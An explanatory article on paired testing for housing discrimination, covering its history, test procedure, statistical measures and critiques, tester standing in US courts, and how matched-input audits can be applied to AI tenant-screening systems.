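# Ongoing paired testing of deployed AI systems by outside auditors, on the model of fair housing testing

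## What is a paired test, and who carries them out?

A paired test checks whether a landlord, real estate agent or lender treats people differently because of who they are. Two people, called testers, pose as customers and make the same request to the same provider. They match in everything that ought to matter, such as income, household and the kind of home they want, but differ in one characteristic, such as race. Each tester records how the provider treated them, and someone else compares the two accounts.

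American groups have run paired tests since the 1950s. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the earliest published housing tests to the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, whose testers visited 27 firms in 1953 and 1954 and found discrimination at 22 of them. No American law yet banned discrimination in private housing, so the committee could rely only on publicity and persuasion. New York City's ban took effect in 1958, and two years later local members of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, used tests to enforce it. In one case, a Black family had been told that a Brooklyn apartment was gone. Over the next five days, White testers who phoned were told that it was still available, while callers who said they were Black were told that it had been rented.

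By 1966 campaigners in Chicago were testing without waiting for a complaint, and they gathered enough evidence to file 74 complaints against 16 brokers. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968, and in 1982 the Supreme Court accepted testing as a way to enforce it.

### One rental test, step by step

Suppose a fair housing group wants to know whether a large apartment complex treats Black and White applicants alike. A coordinator first chooses which complex to test. Fairfax County, Virginia, hired the Equal Rights Center, a Washington nonprofit, for a round of tests there between 2019 and 2021. Its staff studied census data for signs of segregation and then picked complexes from listing sites such as Zillow, according to the Fairfax County Human Rights Commission.

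The next step is an advance call to the complex, described in *Discrimination Against Persons with Disabilities*, a guide that Pratt, Herbig and colleagues (2005) wrote for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The caller finds out whether an apartment is really available, what it costs and when the office is open. The coordinator can then invent two applicants who would plausibly qualify.

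The coordinator picks two testers of the same sex and similar age and gives them nearly identical parts to play, each with the same kinds of details: an occupation, an income, the people who will live in the apartment, the number of bedrooms, and a moving date. Oh and Yinger note that when the test is meant as evidence, the tester from the disadvantaged group usually gets slightly better qualifications, which makes it harder for the landlord to argue that the other applicant was the safer tenant. Aranda and Sewell (2015), in *Fair Housing Testing*, advise matching temperaments too, such as by pairing two outgoing people. Their team at the Urban Institute, a research organization, supervised more than 13,000 paired tests and did not accept testers who worked in the housing industry or had close family in it.

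Testers in those studies completed five or six hours of training and a full practice test. Before the visit, the coordinator briefs each tester alone and gives them a written assignment. The two testers then contact the complex separately, close enough in time that the same apartments should still be available, but far enough apart that the agent doesn't become suspicious. Each tester asks about the rent, deposit, fees and lease for the advertised apartment and any similar ones, and asks to see whatever is available.

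Afterwards each tester fills in a report form alone, recording facts such as which apartments the agent mentioned, what rent the agent quoted, and whether there was a tour. Testers do not compare notes. They also do not say whether they met discrimination, because each has seen only half of the test and cannot tell.

The coordinator, who took no part in the visits, debriefs the two testers separately and compares their reports. In Fairfax County, 8 of the 25 rental tests on race showed a difference. One agent quoted the Black tester a higher rent. Another told the White tester that an apartment was available now and the Black tester that it would be available later. A third gave both testers the same tour but emailed a quote only to the White tester. Some of these differences are plainly more serious than others. When the Equal Rights Center retested such providers, it often could not reproduce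 the difference.

### What the law forbids

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in renting, selling or financing a home on the basis of certain traits, called protected characteristics. The Department of Justice's *Fair Housing Testing Program* page lists seven: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, which covers households with children under 18. Congress added disability and familial status in 1988, and states and counties can protect further traits. In an example from Pratt and colleagues, a landlord may not turn a blind woman away from an upstairs apartment because he fears she will fall on the steps.

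Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The standard example is a rental agent who tells a White applicant that an apartment is available and a Black applicant that it is taken. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification. For example, a nearly all-White suburb might give its own residents priority for rent subsidies. The rule does not mention race, but most of the people it moves down the waiting list may well belong to minorities.

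A paired test detects disparate treatment but by itself mostly misses disparate impact. If the suburb's staff apply the residency rule evenly, a Black tester and a White tester from out of town will get the same answer, and the test will show no difference. Occasionally staff apply such a rule unevenly. Freiberg and Squires (2015), in *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing*, describe a suburban programme where a seemingly neutral residency preference also involved disparate treatment. An employee posted an application to a White tester from elsewhere and suggested she might move to the town, while Black and Latino testers from elsewhere got no form and were told to apply where they lived.

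### Why complaints miss so much

People can only complain about discrimination they notice, and an applicant who is told that nothing is available does not see what the agent shows the next one. The Fair Housing Justice Center, a New York testing group that Freiberg co-founded, investigated a landlord who had a thousand apartments and never advertised them. The rental manager at one of his buildings was warm and chatty with Black testers but told them every time that he had no vacancies. He was rather brisk with White testers but showed them apartments. A Black applicant treated this way would have little reason to suspect discrimination.

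It is harder to say how much discrimination goes unreported. Americans filed 32,321 housing discrimination complaints in 2024, according to National Mortgage News' *Fair housing complaints stay near historic peak in 2024*. Private nonprofits processed about 74% of them and HUD itself under 5%, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2025). Oh and Yinger quote an estimate of total incidents that HUD's top lawyer gave Congress in 1986. His staff had extrapolated from a national round of paired tests to about two million incidents a year, though he conceded that statisticians might quibble. That would be roughly one complaint today for every sixty incidents, but the two numbers are almost forty years apart, so the ratio is unreliable. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, it would still be about six times the number of complaints filed in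 2024.

Freiberg and Squires conclude that enforcement based on complaints is inadequate and that agencies should test without waiting for them. Freiberg has spent his career running tests, so he has a stake in that conclusion. Still, it is hard to see how a complaint system could have reached that rental manager.

### Who tests, and for what purpose

Enforcement testing gathers evidence against a particular provider, while research testing estimates how common discrimination is in a market. Researchers draw a random sample of advertisements, use the same script for every test and report averages. HUD has sponsored four such national studies since 1977, and the 2012 study included more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Enforcement testers adapt the test to the landlord and can make repeat visits. Freiberg and Squires describe several New York cases in which agents first told both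 testers that someone else had already applied for the only apartment. Each tester then returned with a "spouse" of the same race, and the agents told the White couples that several apartments had become available but told the Black couples that there was still nothing. Researchers whose script ended with the first visit would have recorded equal treatment in these cases.

Many enforcement tests begin with a complaint. In 2009 a Black couple in La Crosse, Wisconsin, were told that an apartment complex was full. A White friend phoned and was told there were vacancies, but when the couple rang again fifteen minutes later, they were again told there were none. A fair housing council in Milwaukee ran two tests that confirmed the refusal, and the couple received $47,500. Other tests begin without a complaint, when a group looks at who lives in a building or neighbourhood and wonders why.

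Private nonprofit groups do much of this testing. Oh and Yinger count 98 that were engaged in enforcement in 2011, helped by federal grants. Such groups ran more than 5,000 tests in 2006. The Justice Department has had its own programme since the early 1990s and uses both trained volunteers from its non-lawyer staff and hired groups. States and counties commission tests. Journalists and academics also run them, and academics often do so by email, using names to signal race.

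In 2024, the Housing Rights Center, a Los Angeles nonprofit, ran more than 120 state-sponsored tests by phone and nearly 100 in person across Los Angeles and Ventura counties. The California Civil Rights Department's *During Fair Housing Month, Civil Rights Department Shares New Data* (2025) reports that 54% of 54 properties, or about 29, discriminated against renters with housing vouchers. These vouchers, often called Section 8, are a federal subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent. The federal Fair Housing Act does not list voucher use among its protected characteristics, but California law has banned landlords from refusing voucher holders since 2020. Testers also found racial discrimination at 22% of 90 properties.

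LAist's *It's illegal, but many SoCal landlords still turn away renters* reports that landlords refused outright in 45% of the voucher cases, about 13 properties, which a single caller could have established. In the rest, landlords steered voucher holders to less desirable apartments or offered them worse terms, which can be detected only by comparing their offers with someone else's. Capital & Main's *Los Angeles Biggest Landlords Avoid Section 8 Tenants* (2026) describes a similar pattern. The outlet's hired testers contacted 65 buildings, and only one company categorically rejected vouchers in many of its buildings, though a spokesperson says its managers welcome them.

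A spokesman for the California Apartment Association dismissed the state's results as "based on a small, non-representative sample". He is right about the sample, as the department had already acknowledged. An earlier round put the voucher figure at 47.5% of 80 properties (California Civil Rights Department, 2022), but the difference between the rounds is not evidence that landlords got worse. The tests do show that discrimination against voucher holders was easy to find five years into the ban.

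The best-known journalistic effort is *Long Island Divided*, which the New York newspaper Newsday published in 2019 after three years of work. Its testers posed as home buyers, carried hidden cameras and completed 86 paired tests of real estate agents. In 34 of them, or 40%, the minority tester appeared to get worse treatment: 19 of 39 tests with Black testers, 12 of 31 with Hispanic testers and 3 of 16 with Asian testers. One agent refused to take a Black customer to see houses before a lender had approved a loan, though a month earlier she had asked a White customer with no such approval, "When can you start looking at houses?"

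Newsday counted a case only if two outside experts, working separately, both saw evidence of a violation. The paper paid one of them, Freiberg, to help organize the tests and train the testers, but not to judge the results. The experts saw only the tests that Newsday had already picked out as suspicious, so their review could remove false alarms but not find anything the reporters had missed. The paper tested each agent once, and acknowledged that one test gives little insight into an agent's general conduct. Martine Hackett, a Black professor who met seven agents and got unequal treatment from three, said she would have had no idea of it without the testing.

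### When the landlord is software

Some landlords now leave part of the agent's job to software that scores applicants or answers their questions. Two parties are then involved instead of one. The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer, here the landlord, uses it on people. A lawsuit alleged that the use of SafeRent, a scoring system for prospective tenants, discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Statement of Interest in Fair Housing Act Case*, Kristen Clarke, then head of the Civil Rights Division, said that neither housing providers nor screening companies escape liability by relying on an algorithm.

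Applicants deal with the deployed system, which is the AI product with its prompts, filters and settings, not just the underlying model. Settings alone can decide a test's result. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) describe how the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The group replied that 80% was the default, so police were likely to use it.

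An outside auditor is a tester or reviewer who is neither the developer nor the deployer, and it always matters who chose the auditor and who pays. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see how the system works inside. Fair housing testers have a similar limitation, because they cannot see what a housing agent is thinking.

In a paired test of an AI system, the matched pair is two inputs. The auditor writes a rental application, copies it, changes the name or adds a mention of a wheelchair, submits both versions and compares the answers. Vecchione and colleagues describe audits in which programs, which researchers call "sock puppets", impersonate users in this way. The two applications can match far more closely than two human testers can, because they can be identical except for the change. With human testers, a coordinator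 cannot assign race at random or rule out that an agent preferred one tester for some other reason. The weakness of paired applications is that the changed detail can signal more than one trait, as when a first name suggests class or age as well as race.

Exact matching can hide racial disparities. If a screening score is based on credit history, two applicants with identical histories will get identical scores whatever their race, so the test will find no difference even if the score excludes far more Black applicants than White ones.

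## What can a set of matched results prove?

For any one kind of treatment, such as whether the agent offers to show the advertised apartment, a paired test can end in four ways. The agent may make the offer to both testers, to neither, only to the White tester or only to the Black tester. The last two results are called discordant pairs, and the evidence is the number of each.

### The gross and net measures

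The gross measure is the share of all pairs in which the agent favoured the White tester. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester. In HUD's 2012 study, agents told the White tester about more apartments in 27.5% of rental tests with Black testers and told the Black tester about more in 18.5%, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search*. The gross measure was therefore 27.5% and the net measure 9 percentage points. Newsday's 40% figure for Long Island was a gross measure, although its expert reviewers may have removed some accidental differences.

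The gross measure is usually too high because some differences happen by chance. Someone may rent the apartment between the two visits, or a distracted agent may forget about a vacancy. Such accidents should hurt White testers about as often as Black testers, so researchers calculate a net measure by subtracting the share of tests that favoured the Black tester from the share that favoured the White tester. But this can remove too much. An agent might hide an apartment in a mostly Black neighbourhood from a White customer because she is White. That is also discrimination, yet in the net measure it cancels out a case in which an agent turned a Black customer away. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (Turner, Ross and colleagues, 2002), the report on HUD's 2000 study, therefore treats the gross measure as an upper bound and the net measure as a lower bound, though it gives prominence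 to the gross figures. The report on the next study, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), prefers the net measure because 25 years of analysis suggested that gross figures contain a lot of random noise.

The net measure is not a guaranteed minimum either. The economist Joseph Altonji points out in *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002), a National Research Council workshop report, that the measure will be too high if the testers differ systematically in ways that nobody matched. If a study's White testers were more confident, for instance, agents might favour them for that.

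Researchers can measure chance directly by sending three testers, two of them of the same race, since race cannot explain a difference between those two. The annexes to HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* describe a small trial of this method in Baltimore and Miami. In about 70 rental tests with Black and White testers, agents gave two testers of the same race different answers about whether the advertised apartment was available 15.5% of the time. They favoured the White tester over the Black tester 9.9% of the time, and the Black tester over the White tester 5.6% of the time. Chance alone could therefore account for the whole gap between Black and White testers on this question. The researchers suggest that agents who fear testers may be careful when a Black and a White customer arrive close together, but not when two White customers do.

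The result was the opposite for invitations to fill out an application. Agents favoured the Black tester in 29.6% of tests, far more than the 9.9% difference between testers of the same race, so some agents may have favoured Black testers because of race. For most other kinds of treatment, the trial found no significant departure from the assumption behind the net measure, but it was too small to support firm conclusions.

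### Could chance explain the gap?

Suppose a fair housing group runs 200 pairs. The agent favours the White tester in 30, favours the Black tester in 14, and treats both alike in the other 156. The gross measure is 30/200, or 15%. The net measure is (30 − 14)/200, or 8%.

McNemar's test, a standard method for matched data, shows how easily chance could produce a split this uneven. It uses only the 44 discordant pairs, because the other 156 carry no information about which way the agents lean. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 22 to 22. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

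(30 − 14)² / 44 = 256 / 44 ≈ 5.8

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.016), so most researchers would conclude that the split was not due to chance alone. The formula is an approximation, and HUD's annexes instead recommend counting the coin-toss outcomes exactly, which is safer in small samples. For a split of 30 to 14, this gives p ≈ 0.023, or 0.011 if one counts only splits against the Black tester.

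A small p-value does not mean a large gap. If the group had needed 1,600 pairs to find the same 30 and 14, the p-value would be unchanged but the net measure would be only 1%. The calculation also assumes that the group checks the result once, rather than repeatedly as the data arrive, and that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if the same two people carry out many of them.

An auditor also can't tell from the total which agents discriminated. If the net measure is right, about 16 of the 30 agents who favoured the White tester did so because of race, and the other 14 did so by chance.

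### When one pair is enough

A lawsuit against one landlord does not require evidence of how landlords behave on average. Suppose an agent tells a Black tester at ten o'clock that nothing is available, then offers a White tester an apartment at eleven. The agent could claim that the apartment came free within the hour, or that he had not known about it, but the landlord's records and the advance call would help to check both claims. If neither holds up, the agent lied to the Black tester.

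The order of the visits affects how strong the evidence from such a pair is. In one test from HUD's 2012 study, an agent showed a White tester a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment. Two hours later, the same office told a Hispanic tester that nothing was available. The difference suggests discrimination, but somebody could conceivably have taken both apartments between the visits. A third contact can rule out that explanation, as it did in La Crosse, where the Black couple called back after their White friend had heard of vacancies.

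A subtler difference proves much less by itself. An agent who mentions three apartments to one tester and two to the other may have forgotten one, so a group would need to test the same agent repeatedly to show a pattern. Research studies rarely do this. Turner and colleagues caution that HUD's 2000 tests were not designed to gather evidence for individual cases. They add that individual discrimination can occur even where the survey finds no overall pattern.

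### What HUD's national studies measured

The table gives results for Black testers in HUD's four national studies, as Oh and Yinger compile them. Each pair of percentages gives the gross measure first, then the net measure. Each test count covers all racial and ethnic groups in that study.

| Year | Tests | Metropolitan areas | Renters: advertised home available | Renters: saw more homes | Buyers: advertised home available | Buyers: saw more homes |
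|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 3,264 | 40 | 30 / 19 | 27 / 6 | 21 / 10 | 38 / 10 |
| 1989 | 3,800 | 25 | 19 / 7 | 34 / 19 | 10 / 4 | 24 / 12 |
| 2000 | 4,600 | 23 | 12 / 4 | 23 / 7 | 16 / 1 | 43 / 12 |
| 2012 | 8,047 | 28 | 5 / 0 | 18 / 3 | 13 / −1 | 37 / 9 |

Outright denial of the advertised home had almost disappeared by 2012, at least for well-qualified testers. The net measure of denial for Black renters fell from 19% in 1977 to zero in 2012. But agents still showed Black buyers fewer homes, and the net figure for that difference hardly changed in 35 years. For Black renters, the same figure rose before it fell, possibly because agents who would once have refused them had begun to show them some homes.

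Agents showed Hispanic buyers fewer homes in 1989, with a net measure of 13%, but that gap had gone by 2000. For Hispanic renters, the measure fell only from 10% in 1989 to 8% in 2012. The 2012 study also counted homes and found that agents told Black renters of 11.4% fewer available homes than White renters and showed them 4.2% fewer. For Black buyers, both gaps were about 17%.

The trend is less precise than it looks in the table. In 1977 the Black tester always went first in rental tests and the White tester always went first in sales tests, so a house sold between the visits counted as discrimination, while an apartment rented between them counted in the Black tester's favour. Later studies randomized the order. The 1977 testers also asked for a type of home rather than a particular one. Even between 2000 and 2012, most changes were too small to distinguish from sampling error. One exception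 was the fall in how often Black renters were told that the advertised apartment was unavailable. The figures alone cannot show whether enforcement caused any of the decline.

All four studies began from advertisements, so they missed homes that landlords never advertise, such as the New York landlord's thousand apartments. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) lists further gaps. The 2000 study drew its main sample from Sunday newspapers, although most buyers did not find their home that way, and it excluded apartments that owners rented out themselves. Agents may also advertise their most attractive homes to bring in customers.

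The tests also stopped before anyone filed an application or negotiated a lease, and every tester was clearly able to afford the home. Other research suggests that agents discriminate more against applicants who barely qualify. For these reasons, Turner and colleagues think their 2012 results probably understate discrimination in the market.

Paired tests may overstate the discrimination that a typical renter faces. Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) objects that audits sample the average firm, while the level of discrimination in a market depends on the marginal firm. Minority renters who know which landlords to avoid may be treated less unequally than randomly assigned testers, although avoiding those landlords is itself a burden. A paired study measures how providers treat the testers sent to them, and inferring a typical renter's experience from that requires further evidence.

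### The Heckman-Siegelman critique

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised the most serious technical challenge to paired testing. They wrote about job applicants, but much of their argument also applies to housing.

Two testers matched on age, income and script still differ in manner and appearance, and because everything else is equal, these small differences can decide the outcome. Testers may also expect discrimination and behave accordingly. In the employment studies that Heckman and Siegelman criticized, trainers had told testers that discrimination was pervasive. Housing researchers sometimes hide a study's purpose from testers to prevent this, but HUD's 1989 and 2000 studies did not, because minority testers needed to be prepared for how they might be treated. In 1989, one agent saw a Black tester get out of a car, jumped into his own and drove off.

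John Yinger, who worked on both studies, replied that unmatched traits were unlikely to be an important source of bias in housing. The 2000 study recorded testers' real incomes and education, and controlling for them made little difference. This is reassuring, though it cannot rule out bias from traits that nobody recorded.

The harder part of the critique applies even when the paper applications are identical. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark 2012) explains it with a model of hiring that also fits a landlord. Suppose the landlord accepts anyone whose overall quality is above a threshold. The application shows part of that quality, and he has to guess the rest. He believes the hidden part averages zero for both races but varies more among White applicants, with a standard deviation of 2 points rather than 1.

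A researcher now sends the landlord two identical applications that fall one point below the bar. If hidden quality follows a bell curve, about 31% of such White applicants would clear the bar but only 16% of such Black applicants, because fewer Black applicants have unusually high hidden quality. If both applications were two points stronger, the gap would reverse, to 69% for White applicants and 84% for Black applicants. The landlord applies the same bar throughout and dislikes neither group, but the researcher could find a gap in either direction depending on how strong the fictitious applications were.

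In symbols, the probability of acceptance is

Φ((x + γ − c) / σ)

where x is the quality on paper, c is the bar, σ is the spread of hidden quality, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The term γ is a penalty for race, which is negative if the landlord marks Black applicants down and zero for White applicants. A study that uses only one standard of application cannot tell whether γ or σ produced the gap.

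Neumark's correction uses applications of varying quality. In the example, two extra points raise the White applicants' chances by 38 percentage points and the Black applicants' chances by 68. That difference shows how much more uncertain the landlord is about White applicants, and when the model accounts for it, the estimated penalty is zero. The method assumes that hidden quality follows a bell curve and that a given qualification is worth the same for both groups. A study with several qualifications can partly check the second assumption, because each one should give the same ratio between the groups.

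Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten studies they could find with suitable data. All 13 job market estimates had originally shown discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. Some of the other seven still showed a large gap but lost statistical significance because the corrected model is less precise. All four housing studies still showed discrimination. In the American one, landlords were 9.0 percentage points less likely to respond positively to inquiries from Black applicants, and the correction changed this to 9.2.

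Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mainly about ability to pay, which an application can show, whereas employers have to guess at much more. That is plausible, but four studies of written rental inquiries are not enough to show that every in-person test is reliable.

The landlord's innocence in the example is also debatable. At the National Research Council workshop, Altonji argued that a housing provider who uses race to draw any inference relevant to the transaction is discriminating. By that standard this landlord discriminates, because he answers identical applications differently based on a belief about race. The critique therefore weakens estimates of discrimination across a market, which might change with stronger applicants, more than it weakens evidence that a particular landlord treated two people unequally.

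### When both applicants are text

Written applications remove the first part of the critique, because there are no human testers to differ. When the recipient is software, both applications can also arrive under the same conditions. Participants at the workshop imagined an experiment with perfectly matched testers in identical circumstances, where the gross measure would be the right one. The researchers running HUD's study replied that no such experiment was achievable, but it is achievable with some screening software. If a program always gives the same score to the same application, and changing only the name changes the score, one pair is enough to prove that the name caused the change.

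If a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, a difference between matched results may again be due to chance. The auditor then has to submit each version of the question repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary on their own, much as HUD's researchers measured chance variation by using two testers of the same race.

The variance problem can also persist in text, because it arises whenever the auditor sees only acceptance or rejection. Neumark notes that discrimination is simpler to identify from a continuous result such as a price, so an auditor should record the underlying score where possible. Where only the decision is visible, software makes it easy to send the range of applications that his correction requires.

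Names remain a difficulty because they may signal more than race. In a well-known experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, fictitious résumés with White-sounding names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes the dispute over whether employers inferred a lower social class from the second group of names, or preferred more familiar names. Bertrand and Mullainathan offered evidence against both explanations, but the debate has continued. One remedy is to choose names of each race that suggest similar backgrounds. The American rental study that Neumark and Rich re-examined controlled for an estimate of the mother's education, which helps to separate class from race.

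A name can also be too weak a signal. For HUD's 2012 study, coders judged how easily someone could identify each tester's race from name, speech and appearance. Agents showed fewer apartments to minority renters whose race was easy to identify than to those the coders took for White. If a reader or a program does not connect a name with a race, the test will show equal treatment even where a clearer signal would have produced a difference.

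## Why can a tester who never wanted the home go to court?

A tester may be able to prove that a rental agent lied to her, but it is not obvious that the lie harmed her, because she had no plans to move in. The harm matters because Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". Judges take that to mean that a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who simply wants landlords to obey the law does not have standing.

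In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that being lied to about whether a home is available is itself an injury, so a tester can sue without having wanted the home. The same ruling let a fair housing group sue over harm to its own work, a basis for suing that lawyers call organizational standing. Testers can probably still rely on that ruling, but groups now have a much harder time establishing standing, and a group that only runs tests will usually fail.

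### Two testers near Richmond

Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), a nonprofit in Richmond, Virginia, wanted to know whether Havens Realty was steering customers, or guiding them towards or away from homes according to race. HOME sent two employees to ask about apartments in a suburb. According to their later complaint, Havens told the Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that it had nothing available, and told the White tester, a man named Willis, that it had vacancies. It also gave the same false answer to Paul Coles, a Black man who really was looking for an apartment.

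All four sued. Coles and the renters he represented won money and an injunction after a trial. The trial court had dismissed the claims of HOME and the two testers, partly for lack of standing. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court had to decide whether HOME and the testers could sue as well.

The unanimous Court started from the view that Congress had meant to let people sue under the Fair Housing Act as widely as the Constitution allows, so Coleman only needed to show an injury. Section 804(d) of the Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court read this as giving everyone a legal right to truthful information about housing, and held that Havens had injured Coleman by violating that right when it lied to her. She could therefore sue even though she did not want the apartment and may have expected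 the lie.

A paired test takes two testers, but only the one who gets the false answer can sue over it under section 804(d). Willis was told the truth, so he had no claim under that section, even though the answer he got exposed the lie.

Both testers had another possible claim, which lawyers call neighbourhood standing. If they lived close enough to the apartments, Havens's steering might have deprived them of the benefits of living in an integrated community. The Supreme Court thought it implausible that one landlord could affect the whole Richmond area, but it let them try to show that they lived nearby.

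HOME had a different claim because, besides testing, it ran a counselling and referral service for people on low and moderate incomes who were looking for homes. Its complaint said, in two rather general sentences, that steering had frustrated this work and that HOME had spent significant resources identifying and counteracting it. The Court held that if Havens had "perceptibly impaired" the service, HOME had suffered an injury of its own, though it would still have to prove the impairment at trial.

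Coleman won the argument about standing but lost her own claim as a tester because she sued after the 180 days the Act then allowed. HOME's claim survived because it concerned a continuing practice, which included the more recent lie to Coles.

### Did the lie really hurt her?

*Standing Alone* (1995), a critique of standing under the Fair Housing Act, calls the Court's reasoning in Coleman's case a "statutory rights gambit": Congress creates a right, and any violation of it then counts as an injury. The essay finds two theories of this gambit in the Supreme Court's decisions, one that lets Congress make anything an injury and one that sets limits. If there are limits, a judge has to ask whether Coleman was really hurt by a lie she may never have believed, about an apartment she did not want.

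In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court limited who can sue by requiring plaintiffs to show a concrete harm as well as a broken law. The plaintiffs were people whose credit files wrongly suggested that they might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent 1,853 of these files to other businesses, and those people could sue because their injury resembled defamation. The people whose files had never left the company could not sue over the false alerts.

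Two years later, Judge Holly Brady of the Northern District of Indiana used that sentence against a tester in *DeBoard v. Ventry Apartments, LLC*. David DeBoard, who uses a wheelchair, had visited an apartment complex and found steep slopes and no accessible route to the mailboxes. He did not claim to have wanted to rent there, and he had filed at least sixty such lawsuits since 2013. Brady saw "no way to reconcile" the older tester cases with *TransUnion*, and she dismissed his suit. She added that she was not ending standing for all testers, only for those who rely on a statutory violation alone.

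That description arguably fits Coleman too. But *TransUnion* did not overrule *Havens*, and a district judge cannot. Coleman also had a stronger claim than DeBoard, because Havens lied to her personally on account of her race. The Supreme Court has long accepted that discrimination can injure people who are "personally denied equal treatment", and *TransUnion* cited the case that phrase comes from. DeBoard's complaint was about the building, and nobody at the Indiana complex had treated him differently from other visitors.

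The weak point in Coleman's claim is that the closest traditional lawsuit is one for fraud, and a fraud victim normally must have believed the lie. The federal appeals court for Indiana, Illinois and Wisconsin raised this difficulty in 1990. It called tester standing "dubious" because testers suffer only the harm they invite, but it followed *Havens* anyway, as the Northern District of Indiana recounts. In 2000 it went further and let two Black women sue as employment testers, even if they had not really wanted the jobs.

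In 2022, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama took another approach. It held that a disabled tester who said discrimination had left her feeling frustrated and humiliated had suffered a concrete injury, whether or not she planned to use the service. Brady was unpersuaded, and DeBoard had not claimed to feel humiliated. Brady also doubted that someone who tests buildings more or less for a living could credibly make that claim. That seems too broad as a general rule. Experienced testers may well find it humiliating when an agent lies to them because they are Black, but they would have to say so truthfully and be ready for questions about it.

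### The woman who sued 600 hotels

Deborah Laufer, the tester who won in Florida, uses a wheelchair. She looked for hotel websites that did not say whether the rooms were accessible. A federal regulation requires hotels to give this information. In five years she filed more than 600 lawsuits against hotels, most of which she did not intend to visit. She often offered to settle at once if the hotel fixed its website and paid $10,000 in lawyers' fees.

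Three federal appeals courts had held that Laufer had standing and three that she did not, and the Supreme Court agreed to resolve the split. A court in Maryland then suspended one of her lawyers for lying to hotels about fees (an appeals court later set the suspension aside on procedural grounds), and Laufer dropped her cases. In *Acheson Hotels, LLC v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether she had standing, but warned that it might not do the same if another plaintiff withdrew so late.

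Justice Clarence Thomas was the only justice who would have decided the question, and he would have ruled against Laufer. He summed up standing with a question borrowed from Justice Scalia, "What's it to you?", and argued that monitoring compliance with the law is a job for public officials. An official could have told the hotel about the problem and given it a chance to update its website. Voters can hold officials to account for how they use that discretion, but Laufer was accountable to nobody, and the disability law she relied on does not allow private plaintiffs to win damages.

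Thomas accepted Coleman's answer to that question. He said her case differed from Laufer's because the Fair Housing Act gives each person a right to truthful information, while the disability law only forbids discrimination. Although he wrote more sharply against private enforcers than any other justice, he did not challenge the core of *Havens*. On his view, a tester who sues over a lie about an apartment is enforcing her own right, even if she also does the public a service.

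The worry about serial litigants is reasonable, because a small hotel may well pay $10,000 to avoid a lawsuit, whatever the merits. But the number of lawsuits does not show that they are unfounded, since a tester who finds 600 hotels breaking a rule has found 600 violations. Courts can also punish lawyers who lie about their fees without turning away honest testers. Thomas's point about accountability is harder to answer, because a private tester does choose whom to pursue. The best reply is probably that Congress knew this when it gave rights to "any person" and let private people enforce them.

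### When a group says it was harmed

For decades, some courts read HOME's victory broadly and treated the money a group spent responding to discrimination as its injury. But that reading lets a group give itself the right to sue any landlord by paying for a test. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington called this kind of harm "self-inflicted" because it came from the group's own budget decisions.

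A testing group lost on a similar objection in *Louisiana Fair Housing Action Center v. Azalea Garden Properties* (2023), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Over several years, five of the group's testers had asked an apartment complex whether a criminal record would disqualify an applicant. The complex's written policy was to reject anyone with a felony, or with a misdemeanour from the past five years. But its agents told four of the testers that an automated system would reject applicants with a record and that the agents had little say in it. The group sued on the theory that a blanket ban has a disparate impact on Black applicants, who are more likely to have a record.

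The group claimed three kinds of harm, and the judges rejected all of them:

- It had paid testers and staff to investigate the complex. But testing was the group's routine activity, so this was no injury.
- It had run an education campaign in the affected community. Its lawyer conceded that it did this whenever it found discrimination, so this looked like routine work too.
- It had shifted resources away from its annual conference, its search for sponsors and its training for landlords. This came closest, but the group had not said that it cancelled, postponed or cut back any of them.

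Judge James Ho, who agreed with the result, proposed asking whether the group would have suffered any harm if it had done nothing. Under that test, someone who gets punched in the nose can sue whether or not he goes to hospital, but a bystander who goes to hospital to support him can't. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, pointing out that HOME's complaint against Havens had been vaguer than this one, and that a group does not lose standing because it could have chosen to fight elsewhere. She was right about the complaints, but the Supreme Court soon supported the majority's reading of *Havens*.

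In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the Supreme Court (2024) ruled against medical associations that objected to looser federal rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The associations had paid for their own studies, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration and campaigned, which diverted resources from their other priorities. The Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing", because otherwise any group could challenge almost any policy it disliked by spending a dollar to oppose it.

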